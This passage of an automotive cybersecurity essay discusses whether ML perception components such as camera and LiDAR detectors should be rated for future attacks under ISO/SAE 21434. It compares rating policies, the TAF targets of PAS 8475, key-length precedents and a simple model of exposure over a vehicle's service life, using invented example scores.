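Before support ends, the maker can re-rate every ML component one last time, tell owners which risks remain and switch off optional functions with unacceptable risks. It can't so easily switch off compulsory functions such as emergency braking, which may have to keep running on the last model the maker supplied.

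## Whether the first rating should allow for future attacks

A maker could avoid some of these late repairs by assuming that attacks will improve when it first rates a component. Engineers choose the camera, the LiDAR and the computer years before the sale, when a higher rating leads to a design change instead of a recall. But nobody knows which attacks will come, and protecting against one that never does costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy.

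A maker can choose between four policies. The table applies them to the invented trailer patch, which scored 34 points in June 2024 and 11 when someone released code in September 2026:

| Policy | Record in June 2024 | Consequence for the design | Effect of the code release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate what is feasible today | 34 points, very low, risk value 2 | None | The rating jumps to high, and the maker has to deal with cars already sold |
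| Rate for a follower | 11 points, high, risk value 5 | Reduce the risk before the sale | None |
| Keep today's rating but design to a stricter target | Very low, plus a target for the design | Add protection that survives publication | Small, if the design meets the target |
| Rate each period separately | Very low until the end of 2027, then high | Prepare a fix for 2028 | The fix comes more than a year late |

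### Rating what is feasible today

The first policy fits Annex G's definition of elapsed time, which analysts judge against expert knowledge at the time of the rating. Other people can also check such a rating, because two analysts who disagree about the 34 points can read the same published papers, but not papers that will come out in 2031. ISO/SAE (2021) say the standard is meant to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", and its monitoring duties only make sense if analysts update ratings as new research appears.

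Waiting also lets engineers learn from published attacks which weaknesses to fix, whereas a defence against an unknown attack may protect the wrong thing. Some attacks also turn out to be harder than they first looked. A carmaker that redesigned its car in 2020 to resist fake vehicles injected into its LiDAR data might have paid for protection that random pulse timing already provided.

The policy depends on the maker noticing an advance and responding in time. That is realistic for a model that the maker can retrain and send out within months, but much less so for a sensor, which takes a year or more to replace, or for a car whose support has ended.

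Makers also have an incentive to prefer this policy for the wrong reason, since a low first rating means less work and less testing by the approval authority.

### Rating for the follower

Breier and Hou take the opposite view for attacks on chips. Under their rule 1, analysts rate a hardware attack as if the attacker were reproducing a known one, unless evidence shows that it needs fresh preparation on every unit. Their reason is that vehicles stay in service for more than a decade, and in that time the procedures, the settings and any secret shared by a whole class of vehicles will reach later attackers.

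Rule 1 covers published attacks. For unpublished attacks, analysts use the follower's scores until they have the required evidence of resistance. Breier and Hou argue that a feasibility rating is always a claim about how well an implementation resists attack, so a rating of very low is a claim of strong resistance, "whether or not anyone has checked it".

The argument also applies well to ML. If a detector's attack feasibility is rated very low only because nobody has published an attack on it, the rating reflects the state of the literature and is little evidence of how hard the detector is to attack. The exception in rule 1 would also rarely apply, since every car in a model line usually runs the same network.

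The scores themselves don't carry over from chips, so a maker would need its own reference values for patches and lasers. The LiDAR record gives a rough idea of how well such values would have worked. For example, the maker could have assumed a follower with the December 2026 scores for hiding a pedestrian, which add up to 18 points, a medium rating.

An analyst who used these values in March 2024 to rate an attack that hides a pedestrian would have reached the right rating about a year before the road test at 60 km/h. The same values would have given a ghost car attack a medium rating in 2020, but the right rating for sensors with random timing was very low. An analyst at the time had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart.

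### Designing to a stricter target

Under the third policy, the maker leaves the rating as it is and allows for future attacks in the design. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will introduce targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which could express this allowance. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman) describes TAF as the "expected attack feasibility rating for an item or component" after the maker has applied security controls. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* (Krzeszewski, 2024) calls it a target level that makes the remaining risk acceptable. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low.

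The working group designed TAF mainly for contracts. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path and doesn't have to reveal the architecture around it. The supplier can choose its own controls, as long as they are strong enough. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) also presents TAF as a way to specify the "strength" of controls.

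Publication has slipped more than once. Krzeszewski expected the specification in October 2025 and Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still awaiting approval in late November. TAF will be in an informative annex, so no manufacturer will have to use it. In 2024 the working group was still considering other names for TAF, such as "required attack feasibility".

As described so far, TAF would do little about future attacks. Engineers set a TAF only for threats that the maker has decided to reduce. The trailer patch had a risk value of 2 in June 2024, below the common threshold of 3, so it would have had no target. The descriptions also don't specify how long a design must keep meeting its target. A supplier could deliver a detector that meets TAF 2 in 2027 and have no obligation to the carmaker when a paper on a stronger attack appears in 2029.

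Very low is also the lowest level, so a design that scores 25 points and one that scores 45 both meet TAF 3. However, a single release of code could take 13 points off the first design's score and make the attack highly feasible.

A maker can write a better target into its own contracts. For example, it could require that patch attacks stay at low feasibility until 2041, even for an attacker with the model's weights and access to published code. The trailer patch scores 11 points for such an attacker, and a low rating requires at least 20. If the car also brakes when its radar detects an obstacle, the attacker has to deceive the radar as well. That requires purpose-built equipment, which adds 7 points, and expert skill, which adds 3, bringing the total to 21. The risk value would then be 3, which is better than 5 but still at the threshold.

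PAS 8475 also develops cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which determine how rigorously engineers work on a security goal. According to Lightman, a CAL should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. That makes CALs suitable for long-term caution, but only during development. According to Krzeszewski, they do not apply to several parts of ISO/SAE 21434, including clause 8 on continual activities and clause 13 on operations and maintenance. A detector with the highest CAL would get more thorough tests before the sale but no extra monitoring afterwards.

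### Giving each period its own rating

A maker could also split the service life into periods and rate the same attack path separately for each. Neither Annex G nor Breier and Hou's method provides for this. The main advantage of separate ratings is that engineers can schedule improvements to the defences. If they expect the trailer patch to become highly feasible in 2028, the maker can sell the car with the current detector and have a better one ready by then.

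However, the dates would be guesses, as the sudden jump in the range of LiDAR attacks showed. The risk matrix also takes only one feasibility rating per threat. If the maker enters the rating for the worst period, it ends up with roughly the follower rating after a lot of extra work.

One version needs much less guesswork because the maker knows when its own support ends, even though it can't know when attackers will improve. The maker could use today's rating for the years in which it can still respond and the follower's rating after that. A car sold in 2026 with ten years of support would then have a second rating that starts in 2036. The engineers would have to decide during development what the detector should do from that year on. For example, they could plan to switch off an optional function or fit a second sensor from the start.

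### The precedent of key lengths

For decades, cryptographers have allowed for future attacks. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. The designer therefore has to estimate how many keys an attacker will be able to try by the time the data no longer needs protection.

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, based their answer on four inputs: how long the protection has to last, how much security the user wants, how fast computers improve and how fast methods of attack improve. They expressed the desired security as the year until which the user would have trusted DES, a cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. Their default is 1982. They assumed that the computing power available for a dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For a cipher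 as fast as DES, the minimum key length for the year y is then

bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10).

A car that leaves the factory in 2026 and stays in use until 2041 needs a key of at least 102 bits, since the formula gives 56 + 59 × 0.767 = 101.2. The shortest key of AES, the successor to DES, has 128 bits, which by the same formula would be enough until 2075. Planning 15 years ahead therefore requires almost no extra effort from the designer.

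The calculation works only if progress is steady, and Lenstra and Verheul had evidence that it was. For RSA, a public-key method that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, they assumed that better algorithms halve the work every 18 months, on top of the gains from faster computers. They based their table on a 512-bit number that researchers factored in 1999. When they used a 333-bit number from 1988 instead, the results hardly changed, so a forecast made eleven years earlier would have been much the same.

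They also warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular method far weaker or useless. This happened in the 1980s to a family of methods based on the knapsack problem. They limited their advice to methods they thought unlikely to collapse like this, and did not take quantum computers into account.

NIST publishes dates instead of a formula. Its table, reproduced in Keylength's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists a security strength of 112 bits for 2019 to 2030. NIST had projected that it would disallow public-key methods of that strength from the start of 2031. According to a NIST text circulated by NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, NIST now intends to deprecate signatures of that strength after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, because users have to move to quantum-resistant methods during the same years.

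Other NIST drafts use dates in the same way. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes to retire 224-bit hash functions on 31 December 2030. Barker and Barker (2025) removed the time frames from NIST's general guide, *Recommendation for Key Management*, and now refer readers to the separate document on transitions.

After 2035, NIST also intends to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures with longer keys, because a large quantum computer would break those too. A car from 2026 that checks its software updates with an RSA signature would still have years of driving left then, so the maker needs a way to replace the signature method in cars on the road.

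UN Regulation No. 155 already makes carmakers think ahead about cryptography. Entry 26.1 in Annex 5 lists short keys with a long period of validity as a threat, and entry 26.3 lists algorithms that are deprecated or soon will be. An auditor can therefore object to a cipher before anyone has broken it. Annex 5 has no similar entry for detectors that future attacks might fool.

### The precedent of smartcards

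Smartcard evaluators score finding an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores, so a card still gets credit for being hard to attack the first time. Their method therefore only partly supports rating the follower. Breier and Hou's rule 1 is stricter because it drops the credit for the first attack. One possible reason for the difference is that banks usually replace a card after a few years, while a car's chips stay in place until the owner scraps the car.

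A certificate reflects the attacks the laboratory knew about at the time, so the scheme relies on organised monitoring and reassessment, such as the Common Criteria re-examination of known vulnerabilities, to deal with later ones.

Independent evaluation would be hard to adopt for cars. Wooderson (2025) lists the usual complaints in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*: it is slow and expensive, it doesn't scale to the variety of automotive parts, and suppliers have to reveal intellectual property. But accredited laboratories produce comparable results, and companies along the supply chain can share the cost. Slowness is the biggest problem for ML, because a supplier may retrain a detector several times before an evaluation is finished.

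A maker can easily copy the separate scores, though, by recording the points for a first attacker and for a follower side by side and deciding later which to use for each purpose. It should also record the version of the scale. Annex G dates from 2021, and the general evaluation method it derives from reached its fourth edition in May 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

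### Why attacks on ML have no steady trend

A key-length forecast needs a quantity that someone can measure over many years. For a cipher, this is the number of operations an attacker can perform. Attacks on ML have no such unit, because the effort may consist of computing time, getting access to the weights, building an optical device or spending a month on a test track, and progress in one of these is a poor predictor of progress in the others.

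Cipher designers can also plan around a known amount of work, because an attacker who has no shortcut must try the keys one by one. Lenstra and Verheul assume that users will replace any cipher that turns out to have a shortcut. For a detector, however, researchers can't say how many attempts the best possible attack would take, and a maker that learns of a shortcut has no sound detector to replace the weak one with.

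ML attacks have also become both easier and harder over time, as random pulse timing and the sign memory in commercial cars showed. The advances that helped attackers came in jumps. AI agents that adapt published attacks may now change the pace of progress, and if they do, even a good record of the last ten years would not reliably predict the next ten.

The defender also has no easy way to add a margin to a machine learning model. In cryptography, going from 102 to 128 bits of security makes an attack 67 million times harder and has little effect on the car. Adversarial training makes a detector somewhat harder to fool, but it can reduce accuracy in normal driving by several percentage points.

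Some of Lenstra and Verheul's reasoning does apply to attack feasibility ratings. They refuse to base security on what people merely perceive as difficult at the moment, and call doing so "wishful thinking". In early 2024, aiming a laser at a moving car was difficult in this sense. No fundamental barrier prevented it, and a team solved the engineering problem within a year. When analysts give 17 or 19 points for elapsed time, they should note whether the attacker faces a physical limit or only an engineering problem that nobody has solved yet.

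### What late responses cost over a service life

Even without a trend, a simple model with assumed rates illustrates why response time matters. Suppose advances that raise a given component's rating arrive at random, on average once every five years (0.2 a year). The chance of at least one in 15 years is then 1 − e^(−0.2 × 15) = 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.

Suppose also that the maker takes L years to answer each advance. At any given moment, the component is free of unanswered advances only if none arrived in the previous L years. In the long run, the share of time with an unanswered advance is therefore 1 − e^(−0.2L). If the maker takes half a year, the share is about 10%. If it takes three years, the share is 45%. Here are the same figures for a lower and a higher rate:

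| Advances per year | At least one in 15 years | Share of time exposed, half a year to answer | Share of time exposed, three years to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.4 | Over 99% | 18% | 70% |

A new car starts with no unanswered advances, so its expected exposure over the first 15 years is slightly lower than the long-run figures would give. At 0.2 advances a year, that exposure is 1.4 years with the fast response and 6.2 years with the slow one.

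The result depends only on the rate of successful advances multiplied by the response time, so halving the response time helps as much as halving the rate through design. If a component takes three years to fix, the rate would have to fall to one advance in 30 years to match the 10% for a component that takes half a year. Nobody can promise that rate for a camera detector, so where the maker has the choice, faster updates are probably more realistic.

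If the maker ends support after ten years and the car runs for fifteen, the maker won't respond to any advance in attacks during the last five years. The chance of at least one such advance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, however quickly the maker responded before.

The rate of 0.2 is based on very little evidence. In the illustrative scores for hiding a pedestrian from LiDAR, one advance raised the rating in the six years after the end of 2020, which is 0.17 a year. But with only one event, the usual 95% interval runs from less than one advance in 200 years to almost one a year. The model also treats advances as independent, although a new method often leads to several papers in a row. And while an unanswered advance makes an attack easier than the maker planned for, the attack may never happen.

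### Whether everything becomes "high"

The main objection to allowing for future attacks in the first rating is that the TARA would no longer show what to work on first. If analysts assume that instructions will eventually be available for every attack, they will rate every attack as highly feasible.

Part of the ranking would remain even then, because the risk value also depends on impact. But impact does little to rank threats to driving functions, since a large share of them can end in a collision and are therefore severe.

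*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) is an example of working without feasibility ratings. It transfers a method from carmakers' networks to energy storage systems and treats all 37 threats based on impact alone, because feasibility depends on data from each site. The paper calls this the conservative choice but also lists it as a limitation. It leaves 11 of the 24 resulting security goals for future work. A maker with a limited budget and no feasibility ratings would have to make the same kind of selection without knowing which attacks are easy.

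A follower rating doesn't remove that information, however. Publication mostly takes away points for time and expertise. An attacker with perfect instructions may still need secret information, special equipment or a good opportunity. The following invented scores show how five attacks might have looked in mid-2024. The factors are in the usual order (time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment), and every impact is severe:

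| Attack | First attacker | Rating and risk value | Follower | Rating and risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a stop sign with a poster | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 = 1 | High, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 = 1 | High, 5 |
| Hide a trailer from the camera with a patch | 17, 6, 7, 4, 0 = 34 | Very low, 2 | 4, 3, 0, 4, 0 = 11 | High, 5 |
| Hide a pedestrian from LiDAR with a laser | 17, 8, 0, 4, 7 = 36 | Very low, 2 | 4, 6, 0, 4, 4 = 18 | Medium, 4 |
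| Hide a pedestrian from LiDAR, camera and radar together | 19, 8, 0, 4, 7 = 38 | Very low, 2 | 4, 6, 0, 4, 7 = 21 | Low, 3 |
| Plant a backdoor in the maker's training data | 17, 6, 11, 10, 0 = 44 | Very low, 2 | 4, 6, 11, 10, 0 = 31 | Very low, 2 |

In this example, the follower ratings separate the attacks better than today's ratings do. For a first attacker, four of the five attacks are rated very low and share a risk value of 2, while the follower ratings use all four levels. The example deliberately mixes different kinds of attack. In a TARA with ten different patches, the follower ratings would all be high, which would be accurate because the ten attacks would be about equally easy once someone had published the code.

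The ratings for Breier and Hou's model gateway had the same problem at the bottom of the scale. The attack-vector approach gave all seven physical attack paths a risk value of 1 or 2, including the open debug port. Under Breier and Hou's rules, four paths had a risk value of 4 and one had 5. Supplier evidence kept another at 2, and the seventh needed no rating. A policy that rates nearly everything "very low" loses the ranking, as rating everything "high" would, and the problem is easier to overlook because low ratings create no work.

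The objection is stronger when it concerns the harm that high ratings can do. Engineers are under pressure to act on a risk value of 5, and retraining a detector against an attack that never happens may cause more accidents than it prevents. Too many high ratings would also make it harder for an authority to choose what to test.

Recording both ratings avoids much of this. The maker can use today's rating to decide what to work on first, since it shows which attacks someone could carry out now. The follower's rating is more useful for decisions that the maker can't easily reverse, such as the choice of a sensor. If the follower's rating is high, the maker can sometimes leave room for countermeasures instead of adding them immediately.

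### Which components warrant a forward-looking rating

Severity is the simplest test. If the impact is negligible, looking ahead changes nothing, because the risk value stays at 1.

Among components with a serious impact, response time should decide. Breier and Hou's evidence rules for chips combine impact with how far an attack spreads. They let companies adjust the table, but the demands must never fall when either input rises. A maker could build a similar table for ML components with the expected response time as the second input:

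| Component | Impact | Likely time to answer an advance | Rating to use for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader that only warns the driver | Moderate | Months, over the air | Today's |
| Camera detector that triggers braking, on a computer with spare capacity | Severe | Months, over the air | Today's, with a margin in points and a trigger for released code |
| The same detector on a computer that is already full | Severe | A year or more, if a better model needs new hardware | Follower's |
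| LiDAR that is the only sensor for a driving function | Severe | A year or more | Follower's, before the maker chooses the sensor |
| Any detector with a severe impact that keeps running after support ends | Severe | Never | Follower's, for the years without support |

The same detector appears in two rows with different answers because the computer's spare capacity determines how quickly the maker can respond. A maker can therefore rely less on predicting attacks if it makes components easier to change. It could reserve computing power for a second model, use a radar that reports stationary objects even if the first software version ignores them, or mount the LiDAR so that a workshop can replace it. None of these measures requires the maker to guess the next attack correctly. However, the update channel needs its own rating.

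A component that many vehicle models share should be rated with extra caution. If one supplier's detector runs in five vehicle models, a single paper can raise five ratings at once, and the supplier's engineers may not be able to update all five models at the same time. The response time in the table should then be the time until the last affected model gets its update.

Analysts also need to limit which future attacks they allow for in the first rating. If they assume that known methods will spread and that researchers will solve every open problem, only the points for access, secrecy and equipment remain, and those can fall too. Breier and Hou's distinction between known and unknown attacks offers a reasonable limit. If someone has published the method and only the engineering is missing, as with the moving car in early 2024, the maker should assume that a follower will have a working attack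 within the car's lifetime. If nobody has shown that the attack can work, today's rating with a recorded trigger for review is easier to defend, unless an attack on the component would have a severe impact and the maker could not change the component later.
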